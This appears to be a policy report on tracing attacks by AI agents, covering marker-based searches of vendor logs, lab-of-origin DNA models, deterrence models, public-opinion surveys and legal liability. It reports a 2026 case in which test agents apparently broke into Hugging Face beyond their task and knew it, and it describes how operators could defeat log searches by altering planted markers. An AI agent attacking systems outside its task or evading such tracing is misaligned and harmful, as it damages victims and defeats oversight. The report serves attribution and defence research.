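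False matches are a serious problem because innocent sessions can far outnumber guilty ones. If 10,000 innocent sessions and one guilty session were active during the ten minutes, a rate of 1.5 percent would produce 150 false matches, and 10.6 percent would produce 1,060. The researchers present the result as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review, not as an identification. A stricter rule for conversations, which required finding at least six of nine planted features, cut the false matches to 0.2 percent, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79 percent of the marked conversations.

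Marking the agent's content again an hour later would shorten the list. At the 1.5 percent rate, only two or three of the 10,000 innocent sessions would match both times if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because a session tends to stay on the same topic, so one that matched wrongly the first time is more likely to do so again.

Reference numbers avoid this difficulty because two sessions are very unlikely to contain the same long random code by accident. In unfiltered text, the search found every code in the conversations and hacking exercises. An exact code is the better choice for an agent whose operator is not trying to hide.

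The tests were also easier than real life. An AI model wrote the conversations, and the hacking exercises were 15 small puzzles. The false-match rate for those exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so it is a rough estimate. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data and may have improved its results. Nobody has tried the method on a vendor's real logs.

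The time a search would take is uncertain for the same reason. The time needed to find an exact code grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and the largest test covered 13,000. Searching text in the form models store it in took about half as long as searching ordinary characters. Chocron and colleagues believe the method would work at the scale of a large vendor, but they did not test this. It seems plausible because the time window is short and many machines can share the search. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also suggests that a large company can manage such a task when it has a reason to.

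### Where the log search fails

The method cannot trace an open-weight model that attackers run on their own machines, because no vendor receives the text and there is no outside log to search. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their proposal. They include open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers, because that company has accounts and can keep logs.

An empty result would therefore be hard to interpret. The agent might run on its operator's own computers, the vendor might have deleted its logs or refused to take part, or the agent might never have read the marked content. Even if every American vendor reported nothing, an official could only guess that the attacker was a foreign state with its own models.

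An investigator can easily get the agent to read the content while it is talking to its victim. If the agent is moving between networks, the investigator has to predict where it will go next and leave the content there. A wrong prediction wastes time but does not incriminate anyone.

The method might also work on attacks that are already over. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage the agent has read can serve as a marker if no other session contains it. Hugging Face could have given vendors distinctive text from its private systems and asked which sessions on 11 July contained it. That might have connected the two investigations several days before the stolen credentials did.

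But OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its own tests as well as its customers' sessions. The proposal assumes that the vendor is honest and is not the operator. In July the vendor was the operator, so the victim would have been asking the responsible party to investigate itself. A dishonest company in that position could say it had found nothing, and an outsider couldn't check.

Operators can also try to evade a search by interfering with what reaches the model. Rewording can in principle destroy an exact code, although most codes in visible text survived the filters used in the tests. The features are meant to be harder to remove, but the results varied widely. In the five-feature tests, when the interference targeted the features, the search still found most of the marked web pages but only about a fifth of the marked conversations. Interference also often made the agent worse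 at its task, which a determined attacker might accept. The operator of an agent that went wrong by accident has no reason to prepare for a search, so the method is most promising for undirected attacks.

The vendor's logs also contain the instructions that the agent passed to its model, which can help show whether anyone intended the harm. If the instructions were to compare hotel prices and the agent broke into a hotel's booking system, investigators have direct evidence that nobody ordered the break-in. The account alone identifies a customer, who may be a thief using a stolen login, and doesn't show intent.

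Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators already trace individual attackers by combining platform records, server logs, payments and court orders. They expect the difficulty to be the number of incidents, since each investigation takes people and time, and one operator can run many agents at once.

### Engineered DNA and the habits of laboratories

Biologists can usually alter an organism's DNA in several ways to achieve the same result, and their choice depends on their training, experience and available materials. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature". Genetic engineering attribution is the attempt to identify the designer from this signature.

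Most of the research on tracing engineered organisms uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Scientists deposit their plasmids with Addgene, a repository that shares them with other laboratories and records who made each one. Researchers train a machine-learning model on some of these plasmids and then test whether it can identify who made others that were left out of the training data.

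The model ranks all the laboratories in its training data from most to least likely. Top-1 accuracy is the share of plasmids for which the true laboratory ranks first, and top-10 accuracy is the share for which it ranks in the first ten. If a model ranks the true laboratory first for 70 plasmids out of 100, between second and tenth for 15, and lower for the rest, its top-1 accuracy is 70 percent and its top-10 accuracy is 85 percent. Top-10 accuracy may be more useful to a detective, because ten laboratories are few enough to visit.

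Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, ranked the right laboratory first 48 percent of the time. They found that often no single feature identified the laboratory, only a combination of individually common choices. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, raised the accuracy to 70 percent. They trained their model on recurring DNA patterns and simple facts about the plasmid, such as its host's growth temperature. They also avoided splitting plasmids derived from one another between the training and test data, so that the model could not succeed just by recognising a near-copy.

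*PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that did slightly better without machine learning. The program compares stretches of DNA directly and can show which stretches led to its answer, which would be useful to an investigator who had to explain the result to a court.

Alley and several colleagues also helped run a public competition in 2020 on the same collection of plasmids. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that 75 of the 299 teams that entered had a higher top-10 accuracy than any earlier machine-learning model. Averaging the four prizewinners' predictions produced a slightly better result still.

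| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, 2018 | 48% | 70% |
| Search for the most similar known DNA (BLAST) | just over 65% | roughly 75% |
| Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner, 2020 | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

*Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reports a method that ranked the correct laboratory among its top ten candidates 90 percent of the time. The method can also identify stretches of DNA typical of a particular laboratory.

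BLAST, in the second row of the table, is a standard tool that looks for similar sequences and does not model design habits, yet it is right roughly two-thirds of the time. Much of the newer methods' success may therefore come from laboratories reusing their own parts.

The models are more impressive at ruling laboratories out. The combined model had to list 177 of the 1,314 possible answers to include the true source 99 percent of the time. Investigators could then set aside the other 1,137 with little risk, at least if the case resembled the test. This would help early in an investigation, when they might otherwise spend months on an innocent scientist.

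They would also need to know how far to trust a stated probability. Predictions given a 90 percent probability should be right nine times out of ten. After an adjustment, the confidence levels from Alley and colleagues' model differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. For three of the four competition prizewinners, the average difference was 23.5 points. The competition did not reward well-calibrated probabilities, and Crook and colleagues advise relying more on a model's ranking of the laboratories than on the probabilities it assigns them.

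### When the laboratory is not in the data

These models assign confidence scores that add up to 100 percent across a fixed list of answers. A laboratory that contributed nothing to the training data is not on the list, so the model can only attribute its work, however distinctive, to someone else or to a general category for unknown sources.

The Addgene data had a category called "Unknown Engineered", which pooled more than 2,400 laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids each. A model that chose this category for one of their plasmids was scored as correct, even though the answer did not identify the laboratory. This affected the scores only slightly. Among the top tenth of teams, average top-10 accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower on the laboratories that had their own entries.

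To test a case closer to a newcomer's work, Alley and colleagues designed a plasmid that combined parts from two known laboratories, Omar Akbari's and Edward Boyden's. The model assigned a probability of about 35 percent to "Unknown Engineered", 3 percent to Akbari's laboratory and 0.3 percent to Boyden's. This was sensible, since neither laboratory had designed the plasmid. When the researchers showed the model one short stretch of the sequence at a time, it could link some of the parts to the laboratories they came from.

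That could help an investigation, because somebody must have obtained those parts, but it could also cast suspicion on an innocent supplier. Akbari and Boyden's laboratories had shared their plasmids for others to use, and anyone who built something dangerous from shared parts would leave traces of the people who had shared them.

Every plasmid in the tests came from a lab on the list, so high scores don't show how well the methods would work when the maker is missing from it. If, for illustration, there were an even chance that the maker of a dangerous organism had never deposited anything with Addgene, the competition winner's top-10 accuracy would fall from 94.9 percent to about 47 percent, because all ten names would be wrong in half of cases. The real chance could easily be higher, since a secret weapons programme has little reason to share its plasmids.

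Alley and colleagues suggest identifying the country of origin when the laboratory is unknown. Their model could tell American plasmids from foreign ones 84 percent of the time, about as well as BLAST. For foreign plasmids, it ranked the right country first 76 percent of the time. It placed the right country in its top ten 96.7 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because always guessing the ten most common countries would score 83.8 percent. Accuracy was lower for countries with few plasmids in the data. These results are a poor basis for accusing a government, and accusing the wrong country could do far more damage than accusing the wrong laboratory.

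Alley and colleagues write that 70 percent accuracy is not conclusive, and that investigators with such tools should still rely almost entirely on human expertise. Crook and colleagues call the Addgene task a highly simplified form of the problem. An attack would probably involve a whole virus or bacterium rather than a plasmid from a curated collection. The data also end in July 2018, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would trace DNA that a present-day AI model has helped to design.

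### Only sources already on record

All these methods can identify only sources already on record. ATT&CK describes more than 140 hacking groups, a vendor's logs cover its own customers, and the DNA models cover the laboratories that used Addgene. Similarly, investigators could link the anthrax letters to a flask because the FBI's collection included a sample from it.

The methods fail differently when the culprit is not in the records being searched. A search for an exact code finds nothing, so the investigator knows it has failed. Ranking laboratories or looking for the most similar hacking group always produces a top candidate, so the analyst will implicate the wrong laboratory or group unless prepared to answer "none of these".

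An AI agent that has escaped from a test is not in ATT&CK's list of groups but is probably in its vendor's logs, so investigators who suspect an AI system should ask vendors before they look for the closest match in the list. Analysts could add descriptions of AI agents to the list, as they do for human groups, but a popular model has many thousands of customers, so a description would at best identify the model, not the customer running it.

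## Acting before the culprit is certain: decision models and survey experiments

A government with a ranked list of suspects still has to decide what to do. Officials might be 70 percent sure that a rival state attacked their hospitals, and have to choose between retaliating now and waiting for better evidence. Simple arithmetic can help with that choice. Game theorists have studied how attackers and victims behave when attribution is unreliable, and political scientists have asked Americans when they would support retaliation. Hardly any of this research deals with attacks that nobody ordered, so applying it to AI systems takes some extrapolation.

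### A culprit missing from the list

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each suspect's starting probability (the prior) by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if that suspect did it. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the new probabilities.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a state attacked a hospital's network, a 39 percent chance that criminals did, and a 1 percent chance that it was an undirected AI attack. Investigators then find signs of automation, such as the pointlessly repeated steps that Hugging Face saw in July. An undirected AI attack would leave such signs 90 percent of the time, and an attack by a state or criminals would leave them 30 percent of the time, because people use AI tools too. Later, an AI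 developer searches the records of its own tests and finds text from the hospital's network. The chance of finding that text is 90 percent if an AI agent attacked undirected, and 0.1 percent if a state or criminals were behind the attack.

| | State | Criminals | Undirected AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Likelihood of signs of automation | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Probability after finding them | 58.8% | 38.2% | 2.9% |
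| Likelihood of a match in the developer's records | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Probability after the match | 2.1% | 1.4% | 96.5% |

The signs of automation roughly triple the probability of an undirected AI attack, but only to about 3 percent. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.009 for the AI attack, 0.18 for the state and 0.117 for the criminals, and 0.009 is 2.9 percent of the total. An official who still suspects the state is reasoning correctly. If 80 percent of attacks by states and criminals came to show the same signs, finding them would leave the probability of an AI attack at just over 1 percent.

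The match in the developer's records has a much larger effect. It is 900 times as likely after an undirected AI attack as after either of the other kinds, so it raises the probability of an undirected AI attack to about 96 percent. These figures depend on whose records the developer searched. A match among customers' sessions would show that the intruder had used the developer's model. A state can be a customer, so 0.1 percent would be far too low a likelihood for such a match after a state attack. The matching records in the July attack came from OpenAI's own tests.

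If the official never considered an undirected AI attack, the list has only two suspects, at about 61 and 39 percent. Each piece of evidence is equally likely whichever suspect is responsible, so neither changes these probabilities. After seeing the match, the official is still 61 percent sure that a state was responsible, because a prior of zero for the AI attack stays at zero whatever the evidence. A very low prior is almost as bad, since the same two pieces of evidence would raise the probability of an AI attack from one in ten thousand to only 21 percent.

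If a match had a one-in-a-thousand chance under every suspect on the list, most people would ask, with good reason, whether somebody is missing from it. But Bayes' rule does not add suspects, so someone has to think of an AI agent early enough to ask developers to search their logs before deleting them. In the 1998 Solar Sunrise attacks, the teenagers responsible were presumably far down the Pentagon's list of suspects.

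It's hard to say what the prior should be that an AI system is behind an attack serious enough for a government to consider retaliating. The cases of 2026 show that it should be above zero, but they are a poor guide to how high it should be because most of them did little damage.

### How long it is worth waiting

Suppose officials think there is a probability p that their suspect is guilty. Retaliating against an innocent party would cause harm w, and each day of waiting causes harm c. If they retaliate today, they have a 1 − p chance of hitting the wrong target, so the expected harm is (1 − p)w. If they wait T days and then know for certain who is guilty, they avoid that risk, but the delay causes harm cT. Waiting is therefore better when cT is less than (1 − p)w.

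With p = 0.7, w = 40 and c = 1, the expected harm from a mistake is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it is worth waiting up to 12 days. Setting w to 40 means that officials consider wrongful retaliation as bad as 40 days of delay. That might suit economic sanctions, which a government can lift. For a missile strike, w could easily be ten times higher, and it would then be worth waiting up to 120 days at the same 70 percent confidence.

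An attacker who is still active raises c, the daily loss from waiting. Suppose the intruder does damage worth 3 a day, and retaliation would make a guilty state stop. Retaliation stops the damage only if the suspect is guilty, so at 70 percent confidence each day of waiting adds 2.1 in expected damage. That raises c from 1 to 3.1 and shortens the longest worthwhile wait to just under four days. If technicians can contain the attack without knowing who is behind it, c falls back to 1 and the longest worthwhile wait returns to 12 days.

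| Change to the example | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| None | 12 days |
| Officials are 90 percent sure of the suspect | 4 days |
| A mistake would cost ten times as much | 120 days |
| The attacker is still doing damage | Just under 4 days |
| The investigation may fail (an even chance) | 6 days |

The last row relaxes the basic rule's assumption that the investigation will produce the right answer on day T. If the investigation has only an even chance of producing any answer, and the government would retaliate even without one, waiting removes only half of the risk. The rule also assumes that each day of waiting does the same harm, that punishing the guilty party does as much good later as it would now, and that retaliating today is better than never retaliating.

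The rule takes p as given, which is probably its greatest weakness. Officials who have left the real culprit off their list of suspects will be too confident in the guilt of everyone on it. If they set p at 70 percent when it should be 50, they would stop waiting after 12 days when they should have been willing to wait 20.

### Why one aggressive suspect emboldens the others

Attackers can also take advantage of a victim's uncertainty. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it can learn about a possible attack, such as the target, the servers and the style of the code. The signal can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or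 point to the wrong attacker. After seeing it, the defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

Retaliation brings the defender some benefit, and retaliating against an innocent party costs it 1. It therefore retaliates when the benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. A defender with a benefit of 0.4 needs to be more than 60 percent sure. (In the units of the waiting example, immediate retaliation beats doing nothing only if it brings a benefit of more than 12.)

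An attacker compares what it would gain with how much the attack would raise its chance of facing retaliation. That chance depends on how suspicious the other possible attackers look. Suppose a signal appears after 70 percent of attacks by hostile state B and 30 percent of attacks by hostile state A. If each attacks ten times, the signal appears ten times, seven of them after attacks by B. The defender is therefore 70 percent sure that B is responsible when it sees the signal, and retaliates against B. If A becomes more aggressive and attacks thirty times, the signal appears sixteen times, and B's seven attacks make up only 44 percent of those cases. The defender no longer retaliates against B after that signal, although B has not changed its behaviour, so B can attack more often.

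Baliga and colleagues prove that this does not lead to a spiral in which everyone attacks without limit, and that the model has only one equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. If A and B both doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation.

The examples offered in support of the model are Russian operations that imitated North Korea and Iran, two countries already known for hacking. These fit the model but are weak evidence for it, since a simpler theory would also predict that attackers imitate a plausible culprit. No one has properly tested the model against data on how often states attack.

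### When better attribution makes things worse

In this model, some improvements in attribution, including fewer false alarms, always strengthen deterrence, but others can weaken it, contrary to the usual assumption.

In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. It can no longer trust signals that point to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. That makes signals that point to Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia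 always attack.

In another example, American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding it makes them certain that North Korea is responsible, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When it is missing, they are more inclined to suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates less often. North Korea responds by attacking in a third of cases instead of a quarter.

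Developers' log searches could have a similar side effect. Once investigators expect these searches to find any AI agent responsible, finding nothing makes a human culprit look more likely. In the hospital example, it would lower the probability of an undirected AI attack from 2.9 to 0.3 percent. Officials would then be more confident in accusing a state, but without good reason unless every developer whose agent might be responsible had searched honestly.

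Milder ways of retaliating can also weaken deterrence. A defender who can choose a small cyberattack instead of an air strike will be tempted to use it whenever attribution is uncertain, and attackers will know this. The model is therefore a reason to be cautious about answering an attack of uncertain origin with something small and reversible. But a small response does much less harm if the accusation is wrong, and that seems more important than deterrence when an official thinks the attack may have been an accident.

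The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that it should promise to retaliate more often after some signals, but perhaps less often after ambiguous ones. It should concentrate on the adversaries who would respond to the threat. These are not necessarily the most aggressive ones.

### The blame game

Victims sometimes know who attacked them and say nothing. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim to explain why this can be rational. The attacker moves first, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which can mean anything from public exposure to a counterattack.

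The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame. A vulnerable attacker suffers a loss if the victim blames it, and the victim gains g. If the attacker is not vulnerable, blaming it achieves nothing and costs the victim C, because an accusation without consequences looks weak or provokes retaliation. Staying silent has its own cost, n, such as public anger at a passive government. An informed victim knows which type of attacker it faces, while an uninformed one has to rely on an estimate, v, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. (Edwards and colleagues let the costs C and n differ for informed victims.)

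An uninformed victim who blames the attacker has an expected payoff of vg − (1 − v)C, where v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. A victim who stays silent gets −n. Blaming is better when v is greater than (C − n)/(g + C). If, for example, C is 6, g is 4 and n is 1, the victim should blame the attacker only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public outcry raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20 percent, so an angry public can push a government into accusing someone even though the evidence has not improved.

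An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, while a vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim attacks only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and that to deter a vulnerable attacker it has to reduce the attacker's gain or make blame more damaging. This fits Syria's behaviour after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it could not punish Israel and did not accuse it at first.

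The game also shows how an accident could break the peace between two countries. One suffers an attack and blames the other, wrongly believing it was responsible. The accused country has done nothing, so it sees the blame as an unprovoked attack and strikes back if it has enough to gain. An undirected AI attack could start this sequence even if both governments acted sensibly given what each believed.

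Edwards and colleagues discuss this possibility only briefly. In their game, the victim has no estimate of whether the accused is guilty that is separate from whether blame would hurt it. For an undirected AI attack, uncertainty about guilt is more important. A rival state may be innocent but very vulnerable to sanctions, and the formula alone would then favor blaming it.

### An attacker that punishment does not deter

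Both models assume that attackers foresee punishment and care about it, but an AI agent may do neither. In the blame game, it would be an attacker that is not vulnerable, and no accusation would stop it. Baliga and colleagues note that retaliation can disrupt an ongoing attack, build a reputation that prevents later ones, or satisfy a wish for revenge. Against an agent that nobody is directing, only disruption clearly makes sense, and it requires shutting down the right agent.

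Such attacks could still change how states behave. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an undirected AI attack resembles a false alarm, because the defender sees signs of an attack but none of the states it is trying to deter has attacked. More false alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose a government sees ten attacks a year that look like one rival's work, and the rival carried out eight of them. If AI agents add five more that look the same, the rival is responsible for eight of fifteen, or 53 percent. A government that must be 60 percent sure before it retaliates will then stop retaliating, and the rival can attack more freely.

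That assumes the government knows about the five undirected AI attacks. The model's defender always knows how often each kind of attack happens, but real officials may never have considered an undirected AI attack. They would still believe that the rival was behind 80 percent of these attacks and would keep retaliating, but they would be wrong seven times out of fifteen instead of two times out of ten. A rival that expects retaliation for attacks it did not carry out also has less reason to refrain from attacking.

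A state could also disguise its own attack as an AI accident. The model predicts that attackers will imitate whoever is already aggressive and easy to recognise, because suspicion falls there first. If undirected AI attacks become common, attackers will therefore have reason to imitate them. They could do so easily by having an open-weight model carry out the attack and leaving its characteristic mistakes visible. If investigators traced the agent to one of the state's laboratories, the state could still claim that the attack was an accident.

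Threats can still influence the people who run AI agents. Edwards and colleagues describe a case from 2008, when Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza and Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, responsible for every attack from there. Hamas had more to lose than Islamic Jihad and could restrain it, and according to Edwards and colleagues it usually did. A developer or operator is in a similar position, with money and customers to lose and some control over its agents.

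The comparison has limits, because Hamas knew that someone was firing rockets, while OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after it was over. A threat of punishment might have made OpenAI monitor its agents better beforehand, but could not have made it call them off. Very harsh penalties could also backfire, because a company that would be ruined by admitting an accident has a strong reason to keep few logs or to stay silent about what they contain.

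### Support for retaliation when attribution is uncertain

Public opinion affects these calculations by changing how much a government loses by doing nothing. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, measured this by showing 2,025 American respondents pairs of scenarios and asking which response they preferred. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources were 70 percent certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40 percent certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed means of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

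Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and it fell more when the suspected country was an ally than when it was a rival. Responses also varied with party loyalty. Jardine and colleagues think that people faced with an ambiguous attack rely on what they already believe about the suspected country.

Without other information, it makes sense to suspect a rival more than an ally. But if analysts say they are 70 percent certain, that figure should already account for the suspect's motives and record, so people who then add their own suspicion of China are counting the same evidence twice. They might have other reasons to treat the countries differently. Retaliating against Britain by mistake would damage an alliance, so w is probably higher for Britain. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the public would be patient if an escaped agent's attack appeared to come from China.

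In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) described an attack to members of the public and varied whether it was a cyberattack or a physical one, how much harm it did, its timing and how certain the attribution was. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attack had taken a long time to discover or the attribution was uncertain. The same was true for similarly covert physical attacks, so the public does not seem to be more lenient toward cyberattacks simply because they involve computers.

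If slow discovery makes people less keen to retaliate, some of the pressure on a government may fade while its investigators work, which would make waiting easier. But the experiment compared people who read different descriptions, and did not follow anyone through months of waiting for an answer. An attack that nobody notices for six months also differs from one that shuts hospitals on the first day but whose culprit stays unknown for six months, because people would know about the second attack from the start and could be angry throughout the investigation.

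Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support for retaliation regardless of the attack's scale, although they cite earlier studies in which casualties did seem to matter. That disagreement is important for AI accidents because most have so far been minor. If scale makes little difference, even a small attack could prompt calls for retaliation once somebody named a suspect.

People's responses also depend on the type of attacker. In *Hitting Back or Holding Back in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave found that Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson studied attacks by state-sponsored armed groups. Respondents wanted forceful retaliation against these groups as much as against the sponsors themselves, but blamed a sponsor less when it had acted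 through a proxy. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) report both results in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, along with a similar experiment they ran with future army officers.

### What cadets chose

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read one of six randomly assigned accounts of an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The accounts described either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose military action, economic sanctions or no response, and in most cases also chose a target.

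Cadets were more likely to escalate after attacks that a state could plausibly deny, but they chose less intense responses. Sukin and Hedgecock count a response as escalation if it crosses a threshold, for instance by answering a cyberattack with an armed attack, or an insurgent attack with a strike on the sponsor. This definition may explain part of the higher rate of escalation, because a cadet who reads about a cyberattack by insurgents has two such thresholds left to cross, while one who reads about an armed attack by the Iranian army has none.

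A secondary finding is more relevant to AI accidents. In the survey, 245 of the cadets read about an insurgent group with no named sponsor and had to say whether they thought a state was behind it. Of these, 104 said no and the other 58 percent suspected a state, most often Iran (44 cadets), China (29), Russia (20) or Somalia (9). The text had not connected any of these governments with the attack.

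The cadets had some reason to suspect a foreign sponsor. States do sponsor insurgents, the scenario hinted at foreign support by saying that the group had crossed the border into Somalia, and asking people about sponsors prompts them to think of one. But most of the cadets named a government even though the evidence did not identify one, and they disagreed on which it was. Officials might likewise attribute an AI agent to a government when it had no sponsor.

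None of these experiments included an AI system that attacked without orders, so they cannot show whom people would blame for such an attack. Williamson's proxies are the closest comparison, because a company that runs an AI agent, like a proxy's sponsor, can say that it never ordered the attack. But a proxy has its own leaders and aims, and people may find it easier to blame a militia than a computer program. Researchers could easily design a direct test. They would describe the same attack to all respondents, tell half of them that an AI agent might have acted on its own, and compare how many in each group wanted to retaliate against the suspected state.

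### Citizens and officials

These experiments usually give respondents a confidence level as a settled fact, but real officials have to argue about it with analysts who disagree. Officials may also have secret evidence that would change a citizen's mind. Respondents choose from a short list of options and lose nothing if they are wrong, while an official may have to explain a mistaken strike to allies or a court. The cadets are somewhat closer to real decision-makers, but they will start as junior officers and probably won't make strategic choices for a long time. They also tend to be more hawkish than civilians.

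Most of the public may pay little attention to many attacks. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that only 48 percent of Americans in one survey had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about that attack. About half of the women supported sanctions, 27 percent a cyberattack and 13 percent a physical response. Only 12 percent opposed any retaliation. Russia was already the official suspect, so these answers do not show how people would have responded while the culprit was unknown.

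Surveys of citizens are useful mainly for estimating the political damage from staying silent (n in the blame game), and much less useful for predicting how a government will respond to it. Officials often seem to hold back more than survey respondents do. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, tries to explain why the United States tolerates so many cyberattacks. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Abramson and Baram found that governments chose face-saving ways to avoid escalation even when they were confident who had attacked them. Officers in a wargame at the US Naval War College were also cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation.

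This caution is encouraging, but it may depend on the suspect. Officials who hold back because they fear retaliation would have less reason for restraint if they wrongly suspected a small state that couldn't retaliate.

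## Responsibility, reporting deadlines and contact between governments

A victim of an attack by an AI agent may be right to hold the company running the agent responsible, even if the victim is wrong to think the company ordered the attack. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent the attack, which is a separate question from what caused it. The law already separates these questions in other areas. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if they didn't tell the dog to bite anyone.

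### The dispute over "rogue" AI

When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, some people objected to how it described the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who thought that describing the agent as acting on its own made it sound human and took pressure off the company. He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that the model had followed the instructions in its prompt.

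In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". He was struck that the agent had apparently chosen Hugging Face as a target by itself.

Cools has a strong case about responsibility. OpenAI's staff switched off the safeguards, gave the agents a hacking test, and resumed testing two days after finding that someone had taken over one of the company's servers. But METR and Redwood Research found that agents knew the attack was outside their task, which fits poorly with the claim that the model simply followed instructions. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders cannot judge how far it encouraged the agents.

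Insisting that nobody ordered the attack is useful because police who treated it as an ordinary crime would look for the person who gave the order, and might close the case when they found no one. Convicting an engineer would not fix the impossible tasks or the agents' misunderstanding of the scorer, which led to the attack. But saying "the model went rogue" can end an inquiry just as early, because it gives people no reason to ask why the warnings in June didn't stop the test.

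It may also be hard to identify the operator. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Only 17,000 people ran them, an average of about ninety accounts each. Someone with that many agents may not know what one of them did on a given day, but that is a poor reason to excuse them.

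### "The AI did it"

In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

California restricted this defence in January 2026, when a law known as AB 316 took effect. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend against a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. A court can therefore hold the operator liable for an attack even if it accepts that nobody ordered it.

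The excuse is more useful in a criminal court, because hacking laws generally punish people who meant to break in. A thief could say he had only asked his agent to collect a shop's prices. His instructions would be the best evidence against him, but an instruction like "find out everything about this shop's customers" doesn't make clear whether he wanted the agent to break in. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that existing AI governance tools do not record how specific a person's goal was. Investigators may therefore have a complete list of what the agent did and still not know how much of it the person asked for.

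A government might use the same excuse to avoid retaliation, but it would have to admit that the system came from its own country, and other governments would ask to see the logs. It would probably prefer to deny everything, unless investigators had already traced the attack to one of its laboratories.

### When a state is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for a cyber operation if the operation is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) applies both conditions to an intrusion into South Korean military networks. The main rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility.

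Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. If US Cyber Command was running the agent, the shutdown counts as an act of the United States. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state, whether a person or a machine carried out the step. Under Article 7, this holds even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Arguing that the system went beyond its orders would therefore be a poor defence against attribution, though it might help the government argue that it had broken no obligation, since some rules prohibit only deliberate acts.

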